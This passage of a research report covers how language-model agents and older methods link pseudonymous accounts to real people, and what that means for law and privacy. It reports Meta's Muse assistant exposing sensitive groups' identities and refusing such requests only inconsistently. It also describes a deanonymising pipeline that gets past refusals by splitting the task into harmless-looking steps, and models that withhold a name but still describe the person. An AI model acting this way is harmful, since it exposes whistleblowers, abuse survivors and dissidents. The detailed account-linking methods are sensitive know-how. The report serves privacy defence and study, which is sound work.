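Precision also depends on recall. This is a bigger gap in Lermen and colleagues' argument that a low false-positive rate makes any guess likely to be correct whatever the setting. Suppose the program in the last table keeps its error rates of 0.02 but finds only 5% of people who are hiding, instead of 50%. Its precision drops from 96% to 71%, even if every query account has a match. If only 10% have a match, it drops to 20%.

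The closest thing to a test on real targets used Anthropic's interviews with scientists, who had not revealed their identities. Lermen and colleagues' agent proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists it searched for. The researchers judged nine correct and rejected two because details in the interviews contradicted them. That would be a precision of 82%, but they had no ground truth and said they could not fully verify the figure. A wrong name that happened to fit everything in an interview would pass this check.

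### Memorised posts

Language models learn from collections of web pages, and Lermen and colleagues suspect that most of these collections include Reddit and Hacker News, though probably not LinkedIn profiles. A model might therefore recognise a person whose posts it was trained on. In the LinkedIn test, it might even have been trained on a Hacker News biography that still contained the LinkedIn link the researchers removed from the test data.

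As evidence against memorisation, the researchers point out that models did better when they reasoned for longer. That suggests memory alone can't explain the results, but longer reasoning might also help a model use what it remembers. A cleaner test would use only posts written after the models' training data ended. If accuracy stayed the same, memorisation could not be the main explanation.

Lermen and colleagues add that memorisation would hardly reassure people whose posts are already in the training data, because it would make those people easier to find. But if memorisation improved the test results, the published figures would overstate the risk for posts outside that data, such as those on members-only forums, on new sites or from recent accounts.

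### The cost of a wrong match

Suppose a program wrongly links Nora's forum account to a colleague who also cycles to work. His managers would then believe that he insulted them every week, and his wife may believe that he has been writing about a divorce. Overdorf and Greenstadt describe how easily this could happen when an employer supplies the list of suspects. A program that always picks the most likely of ten employees will pick one even if none of them wrote the posts.

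The colleague would find it hard to clear himself. He can deny owning the account, but the real owner would deny it too. Nora could settle the matter, but only by giving up her anonymity. Checking the match may make things worse, because the program matched him by his job and hobby, and a manager who looks into those will find that they fit. A useful check needs evidence that the program did not use, such as proof that he was on a plane without internet access when one of the posts appeared.

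Errors can also do harm without anyone being accused. The 2015 reliability study cites a lawsuit against Spokeo, which combines public information about people from many sites, over inaccurate information that had damaged someone's job prospects. An employer who reads a mistaken profile may reject the applicant, who never learns why.

Someone could cause a wrong match on purpose. In a random sample of 1.4 million Twitter accounts, Goga and colleagues found 18,662 that closely resembled at least one other, and they treated these as possible victims of impersonation. Overdorf and Greenstadt cite experiments in which people misled authorship software by imitating another writer's style. A person who wanted to get Nora's colleague into trouble could open a forum account that mentions his job, his bicycle and his home town, so that the software would match the account to him.

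## Uses, harms and legal limits

A forum moderator who suspects that a banned member has returned can tolerate more mistakes than an employer trying to identify a critic, because a mistaken suspension is much easier to reverse than a dismissal. The moderator also doesn't need anyone's legal name.

### Banned users who return

Chatzakou and colleagues designed their program to catch people who keep back-up accounts to continue posting abuse or extremist material after a suspension. They tested it on abusive tweets in English and terrorism-related tweets in Arabic. The program records each account's profile details, activity, writing style, and place in the network of mentions, replies and retweets. A classifier then predicts whether two accounts belong to the same person, using either the difference on every feature or four similarity scores, one for each group of features.

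The network features suit this task because people who return after a ban usually want their old audience back. Nora has no such reason to talk to the same people on both sites.

The best result was an AUC of 99.5%, which is very good for judging one suspicious pair. But in a search of 10,000 accounts, about 50 unrelated accounts would, on average, still score higher than the true match.

Platforms already remove linked accounts on a much larger scale. Meta (2026) reported acting against a network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages that looked for victims of gift-card fraud, and against about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. In a joint operation with the US Department of Justice, the Thai police and other companies, it removed more than 1.4 million accounts and other assets and shared intelligence that contributed to 63 arrests. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked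 AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes a much smaller network of 35 accounts, some of which posed as ordinary Americans.

These removals show why linking accounts is useful. But a platform can also see the devices, network addresses and registration details behind its accounts, so the removals are weak evidence that topic, tone and posting time would have been enough to link the accounts.

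There is a strong case for linking accounts this way to stop harassment. Blocking a harasser does little if they can open another account within minutes, and the victim often can't tell whether five hostile accounts belong to one person or five. A platform that can link the accounts may stop all five at once without revealing anyone's name.

### Criminal forums

People who trade stolen card numbers or hacked accounts meet on forums where a good reputation under a lasting pseudonym is worth money. In *Doppelgänger Finder* (2014), Afroz, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tried to link pseudonyms on four of these forums, two in German, one in Russian and one in English. Unknown people had leaked the forums' databases, so the researchers had private messages as well as public posts. The forums forbid second accounts because traders can use them to cheat one another.

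The messages were difficult to analyse because they were short, full of slang that replaces letters with digits, and interrupted by lists of card numbers and web addresses. The researchers removed the lists and added features for the slang, which improved accuracy by 10–15% over existing methods.

One program searches for duplicate accounts with a series of authorship tests. It sets account A aside, learns the writing styles of all the other accounts, and estimates the probability that each account's author wrote A's posts. It then does the same for account B. If the probability linking A and B is high in both directions, the program ranks the pair near the top of its list.

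On blogs by people who openly kept more than one, the program found 94% of the pairs with 90% precision. For accounts on different criminal forums, the researchers treated matching email addresses as proof that two accounts belonged to the same person. Precision was 85.18% and recall 82.14%, which would fit a test with 28 pairs to find, in which the program proposed 27 and got 23 right. With so few pairs, the true precision could be anywhere from about 68% to 94%. The test also left out people who used separate addresses, as did Goga and colleagues' email group.

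Afroz and colleagues then ran the program on Carders, a German forum for stolen credit cards, without knowing which accounts were duplicates, and checked its suggestions by hand. They found at least 10 new pairs and another three probable ones. One member was creating accounts to sell to other members, and a sold account breaks the assumption that each account has one author.

Only 682 of the 8,425 members had written at least 4,500 words. But high-ranking members tended to write the most, so the method had the most text from the people investigators would most want to trace. The researchers could not use posting times because accounts on different forums often covered different periods.

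The method does not require the account holders to be criminals, so a government with a leaked copy of a dissident forum could run the same program on it.

### Tools that companies and governments buy

Advertisers usually merge profiles by matching the email addresses, phone numbers or device identifiers that people provide when they register or buy something, so they rarely need to compare writing. If someone used the same email address for two accounts, a company with both registration lists could link them without reading a post. *LLMs can unmask pseudonymous users at scale with surprising accuracy* (2026), a news article on Lermen and colleagues' work, warns that language models could be used to build detailed marketing profiles of pseudonymous users, or to doxx and stalk them. The article does not describe a company that has built such profiles this way.

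Government purchases of social media monitoring tools are better documented. Brooklyn Eagle's *How ICE’s plan to monitor social media threatens privacy* lists products that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses or is buying, including ShadowDragon's SocialNet, which maps people's online networks, and PenLink tools that combine location data with social media data. The fact that an agency buys a product doesn't show how accurately it matches accounts.

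ICE has also hired people to watch social media. In its *Statement of Objectives* for this work, the agency asked contractors to look for threats to its staff and buildings and for "disruptions" to its operations, a much broader category. The Intercept reported that ICE wanted contractors to compile a person's affiliations, possible school or university, and likely relatives and associates. According to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Set Up A Social Media Dragnet* (2025), the contractor would also keep a running total of negative references to the agency.

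Later reports suggest that the plan went ahead. Raw Story's *ICE builds round-the-clock hunt to unmask online accounts* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that found private contractors searching Facebook, Instagram and X around the clock. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) values one order at up to $8.19 million, though the outlet is little known.

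*UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the contractors' powers in more detail, drawing on work by the Christian Science Monitor and the university's Human Rights Center. The contractors may use facial recognition, work out where users are, search for deleted posts and write psychological profiles. They also classify posts as positive, neutral or negative towards ICE. If they use software like VADER, it would probably classify a sarcastic compliment to the agency as positive.

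This programme uses tone to help identify critics, not to link accounts. The documents Maxwell describes show what contractors are allowed to do, but they are not evidence that anyone has matched pseudonymous accounts by topic, tone or posting time. They do show that a government agency wants to know who its critics and their friends are, and linking accounts could help it identify both.

ICE has acted on this kind of information before. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, describes how the agency used social media to follow a farm workers' rights group in Vermont, locate members for arrest, and compile dossiers on their activities and social circles. *She posted about ICE* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that federal agents visited a woman five months after she had posted about the agency and told her to take a post down. Maxwell adds that the agents found her at the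 polling station where she was working, that she refused, and that prosecutors had reportedly not charged her. Both cases show what can happen once an agency knows who a critic is, though neither required matching two accounts by their text.

### Assistants that anyone can use

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an assistant that can send emails, book trips and carry out other tasks. Antipov gives a second-hand account of a two-day test by journalists at Hunterbrook, a news outlet whose affiliated investment firm can trade on its findings. The journalists asked Muse to find people in sensitive groups, such as Iranian dissidents, transgender schoolteachers, and women who had written about ordering abortion pills in states that ban them. Muse returned 10 to 100 accounts per request and added a full name or an employer for some of them.

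Most of this was attribute disclosure, but some was linkage. In one test, Muse attributed several pseudonymous accounts to one owner. In another, it named a person whose identity news outlets had withheld because of the risk of persecution. It refused such requests inconsistently. A few successes don't give a success rate, so the test can't be compared with Lermen and colleagues' results on Hacker News. Muse has an advantage over their agent because it can search posts on Facebook and Instagram, and outside assistants have no comparable access.

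Montana's attorney general is leading an investigation by several US states into Muse, Meta's AI agent. According to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026), the investigation concerns reports that Muse builds profiles of its users and may have shown some of them other people's bank balances. The investigators have also asked Meta about profiles of "every person in the user's life", which could include people who have never used Muse.

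Other assistants have been more cautious with a simpler request. A writer for EPIC, a US privacy group, asked several chatbots for someone's home address, and those from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all refused, at least at first (*Dear Chatbots, Don’t Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing*). Asking whether two accounts sound like the same person is less obviously dangerous.

### Who has the most to lose

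Citizen Lab (2025), a research group at the University of Toronto, defines doxxing as searching for and publishing someone's personal data online with malicious intent. Linking accounts can cause harm even if nothing is published. If the hospital identified Nora, it could pass her over for promotion without mentioning the forum. Her former husband could give his lawyer everything she had written about the divorce.

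The facts that make a whistleblower's complaint credible also identify her. For example, only a few people may have known about a missing box of morphine. Removing that detail protects her but gives readers less reason to believe her.

Survivors of domestic abuse may have moved and changed their names, and a support forum may be one of the few places where they describe their lives. An abuser already knows a great deal about how they write, what they care about and when they sleep, so he needs less evidence than a stranger would to recognize their accounts. A correct match may reveal a survivor's new town or weekly routine. Survivors also have good reason to want platforms to link accounts, since an abuser may keep contacting them from new ones. Platforms can link an abuser's accounts without exposing survivors if they keep the results private.

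When people use a pseudonym to discuss an illness, an abortion or their sexuality, linking that account to one in their real name is enough to reveal the secret. The consequences depend a lot on where they live. A dissident abroad may be safe from arrest while relatives at home are not, so identifying a dissident's associates can be as dangerous as identifying the dissident.

People may also stop writing. The Brennan Center argues that government monitoring will make people who want to come to the United States, and the Americans who communicate with them, reluctant to post about controversial subjects. This prediction is hard to test because unwritten posts leave no trace. If it is right, the harm doesn't depend on how well the software works. Someone with a dozen forum posts might delete them after reading about the Hacker News results, even though those methods would probably never have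 found her, and other members would lose whatever she would have told them.

### When a pseudonymous post is personal data in the EU

The main EU privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes people who can be identified indirectly, for example through an online identifier, so an account without a legal name can still be covered. To decide whether a person is identifiable, a court considers the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, taking into account the cost, the time needed and the available technology.

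The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied a similar test in *Breyer* in 2016. German government websites had stored their visitors' IP addresses. The sites could not identify visitors from the addresses alone, but the visitors' internet providers could, and German law gave the sites a way to get the names after a cyberattack. The court therefore treated the addresses as personal data for the sites. It added that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour.

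Whether identification is likely can therefore change as technology does. When an investigator needed days to work out who wrote a set of posts, a company holding them could argue that identification was unlikely. That argument is weaker if an AI agent can attempt the same task for a few dollars, though it may still hold for accounts with very little text. The exception for prohibited means also fits the threat poorly, because a stalker may use those means anyway.

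In September 2025 the court considered the question again in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the board should have told the commenters that Deloitte might receive their data.

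The court decided three points that bear on account linkage. An opinion is information about the person who holds it, so Nora's complaints about the hospital relate to her as well as to its managers. Data with codes instead of names may be personal data for the organisation with the key but not for a recipient who has no reasonably likely means of identifying anyone. The duty to tell people about the recipients of their data depends on whether the organisation collecting it can identify them, so the board should have told people about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify them.

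The second point will probably help those who receive numbers more than those who receive text. Suppose Nora's forum gives a research company all her posts and replaces her username with a code. Because the posts are public, the company could paste a sentence into a search engine and find her account. It might then be able to link the account to her name using the methods Lermen and colleagues tested. A company that wants to treat such posts as anonymous would need to explain why it could not reasonably do either.

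The GDPR also defines pseudonymisation more narrowly than most people would expect. Whoever handles the data must separate it from the information needed to identify people, and protect that information. Choosing a made-up name, as Nora did, doesn't meet this definition. In January 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published draft guidelines on pseudonymisation. Under the draft, coded data counted as personal if the holder or anyone else could reasonably combine it with the identifying information. The *SRB* ruling, eight months later, put more weight on whether a particular recipient could identify people.

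In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing that approach into the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. This matters for linkage because a company could publish a collection of posts that it could not trace to individuals but a better-equipped reader could. In February 2026, the Board and the EDPS urged lawmakers to reject the change, arguing that it went further than the court had and would weaken protection. The existing definition applies unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments both agree to replace it.

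Under EU law, anyone who links accounts needs a legal basis if the data are personal. A platform that traces a returning harasser can often argue that its legitimate interest outweighs the harasser's. The conditions are stricter for information about health, sex life or political opinions, and the Court of Justice held in 2022 that this includes facts inferred indirectly. These stricter conditions have an exception for information that people have "manifestly made public". If a woman writes publicly about her divorce under a pseudonym, she has not revealed that she is the author, so it is doubtful that the exception covers linking the pseudonym to her.

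### Anonymous speech and government demands in the US

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but its Constitution protects anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Critics of ICE's monitoring rely on the First Amendment, which limits what the government may do. Techdirt argues that counting negative references is not a legitimate use of government power, even when every post is public. Courts may find it harder to decide when monitoring public posts becomes unconstitutional if the agency takes no action against their authors.

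The First Amendment also gives pseudonymous writers some protection in private lawsuits. Suppose the hospital sues the unknown author of Nora's posts for defamation and demands her details from the forum. Under *Dendrite v. Doe*, a 2001 New Jersey ruling that has influenced courts elsewhere, the hospital must try to notify her, identify the exact statements, and produce evidence for its claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against her right to speak anonymously. If software matches her forum account to her named one, the hospital can identify her without going through this process.

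Government agencies often have an easier way to identify an account's owner. Under the Stored Communications Act, they can demand basic subscriber details, such as a name, an address and connection records, with an administrative subpoena that no judge has approved. If the company refuses, the agency has to ask a court to enforce the demand. Wilkins (2026), in *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly*, accuses Meta of being a willing partner of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department. In January 2026 the department withdrew subpoenas for the details of accounts that posted about immigration raids in Pennsylvania, after one of the account holders went to court. Twitter had a similar success in 2017. However, when an agency withdraws a demand, the court doesn't rule on whether the demand was lawful.

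An agency needs no subpoena to link accounts using public posts. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, generally does not protect what people knowingly show to the public. The main argument for an exception is the mosaic theory, which holds that collecting many harmless facts can amount to a search because together they reveal much more than each does alone. A federal appeals court used this reasoning in 2010 to rule against a month of GPS tracking of a suspect's car. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records, partly because they give such a complete picture of someone's life.

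It is unclear whether the theory extends to posts. The judges in *Carpenter* were concerned about cheap, automatic collection, which favours extending it. But the court called its decision narrow, and people choose to write posts, while a phone records its location without the owner doing anything. The strongest point against extending the theory comes from Paleka, although he was not discussing the law. He says in The Verge's *AI agents unmask anonymous online accounts* that a human investigator could in principle have found everything the agent found.

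Practical obscurity has had limited legal effect. In the 1989 case that gave rise to the term, the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a compiled criminal record from journalists, even though many of its entries were public in scattered courthouses. The Court was interpreting a law on access to government files, so the ruling doesn't stop a company or a private person from compiling such a record.

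### Private people who link public posts

The GDPR does not apply to a "purely personal or household activity". A forum member who compares Nora's accounts out of curiosity and keeps the answer to himself can probably rely on this exemption, although the Court of Justice reads it narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the court refused the exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had posted information about her colleagues on a public web page. If the forum member published Nora's name, the GDPR would apply to him, and she could demand that he delete it and claim compensation. National laws protect journalists to varying degrees. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who reported wrongdoing anonymously from retaliation if they are later identified and meet its conditions, but complaints on a public forum qualify only in limited circumstances.

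Some countries also have criminal laws. Since 2024, the Netherlands has punished people who obtain or share identifying details to intimidate someone. Since 2021, Germany has banned spreading personal data in a way that could expose the person to certain crimes. Britain's law goes further as written, making it an offence to re-identify data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it. It seems to have been intended for data such as leaked hospital records. It probably would not cover Nora's posts, because nobody de-identified them on her behalf.

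American privacy laws mostly regulate businesses. California's law covers only companies above certain thresholds and excludes much information people have made public. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that sell background reports for hiring decisions to take reasonable steps to ensure the reports are accurate, which could help the colleague a program mistook for Nora. Neither law would normally apply to a private person who links accounts because of a grudge.

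Someone who links accounts to harass or expose their owner might break the law. Federal law makes it a crime to use the internet for a course of conduct meant to harass or intimidate someone that causes serious fear or distress. Illinois lets victims sue over some malicious doxxing. Collecting public posts is unlikely to be a crime in itself, since a federal appeals court held in 2022 that copying pages open to everyone probably does not violate the main anti-hacking law. It may still breach a site's terms of use.

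Whether these rules apply depends on what someone does with a match. A person who links Nora's two accounts, tells nobody and just keeps reading them would probably break no law in Europe or the United States, unless the watching became stalking, and Nora would have no way of finding out.

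## Safeguards against re-identification

Nora would probably never learn that someone had linked her accounts, so making the match difficult would help her more than objecting afterwards. She can change what she writes, how she words it and when she posts it. Websites can make posts harder to collect, AI companies can refuse to help with a search, and organisations can alter text before publishing it. Researchers have tested only some of these measures, and mostly on short texts rather than whole accounts.

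### Revealing fewer facts

Nora could avoid mentioning cycling and the hospital in her forum posts, which would leave her two accounts with few topics in common. But accounts can still be linked when their subjects differ, as Almishari and colleagues' test on people with several Twitter accounts showed. Nora would also have to give up complaining about the hospital, which is partly why she joined the forum.

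Leaving out one rare fact can protect an account more than leaving out a common subject. In the earlier example, only about one account in a million mentioned both recumbents and hospital work. If Nora deleted every mention of her recumbent but kept writing about ordinary cycling and the hospital, about 1,000 accounts in a million would fit. She would have to recognise which facts are rare, though, and people who ride recumbents may not think of them as unusual.

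Posting less helps mainly when very little text remains. Han Veiga and Eickhoff's test suggests that Nora would have to cut her forum posts to a handful, and that trimming her named account would barely help. Deleting half of a 500-post history probably helps little. Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit histories a year apart, which suggests that starting again under a new name also stops helping once the new account grows.

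Deletion also has to happen before anyone makes a copy. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) used Reddit comments that were already in several large public collections. Deleting a comment from Reddit does not remove it from those collections or from a language model already trained on it.

### Rewriting posts with a language model

A language model can rewrite a post before its author publishes it, which should weaken the clues in its style. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied more than 880,000 texts and found that rewriting by language models reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21–50% but preserved the core content. This helps a writer who wants to keep her meaning, but it also leaves an observer most of the facts that Lermen and colleagues' pipeline relied on. Rewriting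 may also flatten emotional tone, but a complaint about the hospital's management would still be recognizable.

Staab and colleagues tried to remove the facts as well. Their method uses two language models. The first reads a text and guesses eight attributes of its author: age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. The second receives those guesses and rewrites the passages that led to them. The models repeat this until the first model can infer nothing more or they reach a set number of rounds.

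The researchers tested the method on 426 Reddit profiles of up to about 700 words each. Before any changes, GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the attributes correctly. Microsoft's commercial Azure tool, which blanks out names, places and similar details, lowered this to 66.3%. Five rounds of rewriting lowered it to 41.6%. Rewriting without using the guesses left accuracy about ten percentage points higher, and a model that only paraphrased gave very little protection.

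Fifty people also rated the results on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave the rewritten texts 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for keeping the original meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for Azure's. Most said they would be willing to use the rewritten versions online. Repeated rewriting lowered the score for meaning from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

Rewriting worked best on precise facts. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city in 1.3% of cases, compared with 24.6% after Azure's redaction. It still named the right country in 46.1% of cases, but a country narrows a search far less than a city does. Some correct guesses relied on stereotypes. For example, a model may guess that someone who writes about lipstick is a woman, even after explicit mentions of gender have been removed from the text.

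However, the test measured attribute disclosure, and an account can still be easy to link after all eight attributes are removed. Nora's recumbent is not on the list, so the method would not necessarily remove mentions of it. Staab and colleagues also did not study ways to disguise writing style.

Each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment at the time. Five rounds on 500 comments would have cost up to $87.50, while Lermen and colleagues' agent can attempt to identify someone for $1 to $4. Smaller models that run on the writer's own computer are cheaper and don't send unpublished posts to an AI company. The best of those tested performed nearly as well as GPT-4.

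### How much meaning survives

In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested what an outsider could still learn from altered text. They split each original record into single claims, gave an imaginary outsider three of them in different words, and had a program search the altered records for the best match. A language model then judged how much of the original information the matched record still contained.

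The data were patient descriptions from medical exam questions and real conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows how often the search found the right record and how much information remained in the record it found.

| Treatment | Right record, medical | Right record, chats | Information left, medical | Information left, chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 97% | 85% | 85% |
| Azure | 79% | 82% | 74% | 74% |
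| Staab and colleagues' method | 54% | 65% | 47% | 54% |

Unaltered records scored only 85% because the search sometimes chose the wrong record and the scoring is imperfect. Azure's redaction therefore lowered the score by just 11 percentage points. Staab and colleagues' method did much better, but an outsider could still find more than half of the records from three facts. Those facts came from the records themselves, which makes this test easier than matching two accounts on which a person wrote about different things.

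Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested rewriting as a defense against agents that could search the web. They started with 53 of Anthropic's interviews for which an earlier attack had found a plausible identity. Their own method, AURA, first uses a web-searching model to look for anything in an interview, beyond the usual eight attributes, that could identify the speaker. It then masks the risky passages, writes several replacements, and chooses the version that reveals least. If two versions are equally safe, it keeps the more informative one.

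The table shows, as a range, how many of the 53 speakers each of three commercial models could still identify. The last column is the share of useful information that a separate model could recover. The researchers measured this by pairing facts about each speaker with points the speaker had made.

| Treatment | Speakers identified | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar details | 26–40 | 96% |
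| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite with brief instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| Staab and colleagues' method | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 72–76% |

The detailed instructions specified what to preserve as well as what to change, and they produced less private text than a brief request did. Someone who asks a chatbot to make a post anonymous while keeping all its interesting details may get text that is easy to trace.

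When AURA looked only for the eight standard attributes, it protected people about as well as Staab and colleagues' method did. Most of its privacy advantage therefore seems to come from looking for details specific to each text. The sample is small, so 7 identifications out of 53 are consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 25%. An account with hundreds of posts would be harder to protect than one interview, because posts that are harmless individually can together identify their author.

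### Results from 822 simulated interviews

Real interviews rarely come with confirmed identities, so Wen and Li (2026) created simulated ones at Northeastern University for *AgentDoxx*. They found 822 people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to web pages about their work. A language model used facts from those pages to write the interviews, which were about using AI, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. People asked to tell the simulated interviews from real ones were right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing.

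Wen and Li then asked models to identify the speakers, using 15 configurations that differed in the model, its reasoning effort and whether it could search the web. They blocked search results from the Reddit forum where they had found the people. The five best configurations each named the right person for 47–48% of the interviews. For six configurations, 89–97% of the names given with high confidence were correct, so a user could discard most of the wrong answers without checking them.

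These percentages don't measure the risk to ordinary people, because every speaker had a public web page that supplied the facts in their interview. When Wen and Li searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they could verify matches for only 43 people, or 3.4%. Their search used a different model and could count only matches with good evidence, but the gap is still large.

Wen and Li tested the safeguards on 143 interviews that at least one of 12 configurations had already solved, so accuracy starts high in the table below.

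| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Average accuracy | Best configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 97% |
| Names and similar details masked | 0.42% | 62% | 85% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 1.50% | 46% | 66% |
| Risky passages paraphrased | 0.91% | 48% | 73% |
| Risky passages removed | 2.64% | 35% | 56% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34% | 57% |

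Masking failed because ordinary phrases also identify people. A job description, a project and a span of years may together fit only one person, even without any names. Wen and Li report that at least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the masked interviews. The best single configuration also scored 85.3%, so either the other configurations identified no additional speakers or the combined figure is too low.

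A small language model identified the risky passages after being trained on records of earlier attacks, including what the attacking models had searched for. Removing those passages protected people much better than masking names did, but it also cut more of the text.

False details lowered average accuracy slightly further, but at least one configuration still succeeded on 99 of the 143 interviews. Some models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and still gave the right name. If Nora invented a different job or home town, she would also mislead people who answer her in good faith. She could cast suspicion on an unrelated person too, as Wen and Li warn, because a failed search may return that person's name instead.

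### Hiding when people post

Scheduling a post makes its time stamp differ from the time its author wrote it. If Nora delayed each forum post by a random time of up to 24 hours, every hour of the day would become equally likely and her daily rhythm would disappear. But her weekday pattern would blur by at most a day, and a two-week gap in her posts would still be visible.

The main drawback of delays is that replies would arrive after the conversation had moved on. Using delays on both accounts could also backfire, because the two would then share an unusual timeprint, as few people post evenly around the clock. Vosoughi and colleagues, Jeong and Moon, and the boards.ie researchers all studied people's ordinary posting times, so their results don't show how much a given delay would protect her.

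A website could protect all its users by showing less precise posting times. In the invented example of Nora, suppose both sites show only the date. A post from breakfast then looks the same as one from midnight, so an observer can't compute an hourly timeprint but can still compare four weeks of dates.

| Account | Share of posts at weekends | Days active | Active days shared with Nora's named account |
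|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's named account | 50% | 10 | |
| Nora's forum account | 55% | 8 | 7 |
| Stranger's account | 15% | 8 | 3 |

The weekend shares and synchrony still favour the true match. If the accounts were unrelated, about 8 × 10 / 28, or 2.9, of the active days would coincide, which is close to the stranger's three. By the formula that Korayem and Crandall used, seven or more would coincide by chance about once in 1,400 tries. The real chance is higher because Nora tends to post at weekends on both accounts. Even so, a few more months of dates could provide a lot of evidence.

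Showing only the date of each post on boards.ie would have hidden the four-hour period in which it was written, the most useful timing feature for telling members apart. Readers could still have seen whether it was written on a weekday or a weekend, the second most useful. Halimi and Ayday's daily comparisons of tone would also still work.

Showing only the month of each post would hide weekdays and whether accounts post on the same days, but readers could no longer follow a fast discussion. A site could instead show exact times for a few days and then make them less precise. That would protect old posts from people who arrive later, but a program that checks the site every few minutes could still record when each post appears. The site would also have to remove exact times from its page code and data feeds.

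### Making posts harder to collect

Since June 2025, Reddit has let people hide posts and comments from their profile pages. Users can hide everything or choose which communities to show, but they can't hide individual posts this way, according to Neowin's *You can now hide your Reddit posts and comments from your profile*. Histories were visible by default at launch. Moderators can see a person's full history for 28 days after that person posts or comments in their community, according to Stuff's *Reddit users hide what deviants they are* (2025).

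Hiding a user's post history makes it slower for a curious member to read everything that user has written. The posts still appear in their communities under the same username, as Villpress points out, so a program that collects every post in those communities can rebuild the history. Hidden histories also make it harder for ordinary members to check whether a stranger offering medical advice is a spammer.

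X and Instagram let people restrict an account to approved followers, and Mastodon can delete old posts automatically. Strangers can collect much less from a restricted account, but such an account is of little use to someone who wants their advice.

Reddit is moving towards requiring visitors to log in. In July it put a login wall on the old version of its site (Priyadarshini, 2026, *Reddit is ending anonymous browsing on old Reddit*). In October it announced a wider change, which it will first test in selected countries outside the United States. Nearly 59% of Reddit's daily visitors in the third quarter were logged out (Oberoi, 2026, *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it*).

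A login lets a site count how many pages each account opens and block accounts that collect too many. But Reddit's homepage will stay open to people who aren't logged in (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*). Its chief executive also wants people who arrive from search engines to see the post they clicked on (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit plans to make logins the norm*). An AI agent that searches the web might be able to reach posts the same way.

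Lermen and colleagues also suggest limiting how fast programs can request user data, detecting automated scraping, and restricting bulk exports, but they did not test these measures. If a site limited each account to opening 1,000 histories a day, one account would need 89 days to collect the 89,000 candidates in the LinkedIn test. With 100 accounts, it would take less than a day, unless the site detected that the accounts were coordinated.

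Limits therefore make it harder to link a whole site's users than to look for one person. A former husband who already suspects that Nora uses the forum needs only a few pages. Limits also hinder people with good reasons to collect posts in bulk, such as archivists and researchers who study covert propaganda, like Tian and Rizoiu.

Keeping pages out of search results could prevent many identifications. For Wen and Li's interviews, models identified the speaker 91% of the time once the speaker's name appeared in their search results, but even the best configuration found the name for only 53% of the interviews. This safeguard would not prevent every identification, because three models correctly named 15–28% of the speakers without web access, using what they had learned in training.

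### Refusals and misuse monitoring

AI companies can train their models to refuse requests to identify people. So far such refusals have been unreliable, as journalists who tested Meta's assistant found. Li and colleagues explicitly asked three commercial models to identify interview speakers and saw no refusals. Li (2026) concluded in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* that anyone with a web-searching model could carry out such an attack with a few requests in plain language.

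A company that builds a product on someone else's model can also add a standing instruction not to identify people. When Wen and Li tried this on their 143 interviews, average accuracy fell from 75% to 22%, a larger drop than any change to the text produced. The effect varied widely between models. Two configurations that had identified more than 95% of the speakers identified none with the instruction, while Gemini 3.7 Flash still identified half and Llama 4 Maverick became slightly more accurate.

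The answers also revealed more than the accuracy figures show. The 12 configurations produced 1,716 answers, of which 989 withheld the name. In 37% of those, the model had already found the name during its search. In 58%, it described the person in detail, for example by occupation, employer and field of research, and a reader could enter that description into a search engine. The instruction also offers no protection against someone who runs a model without it.

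Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals can stop their pipeline, because each step looks like ordinary work. Recruiters ask models to summarise people's careers, shops use embeddings to find similar products, and editors ask which of two texts fits a description better. None of these requests has to mention identifying anyone. When the researchers prepared Reddit histories from 15,000 people, the model refused to process 83 of them because of inappropriate content, not because of the profiling.

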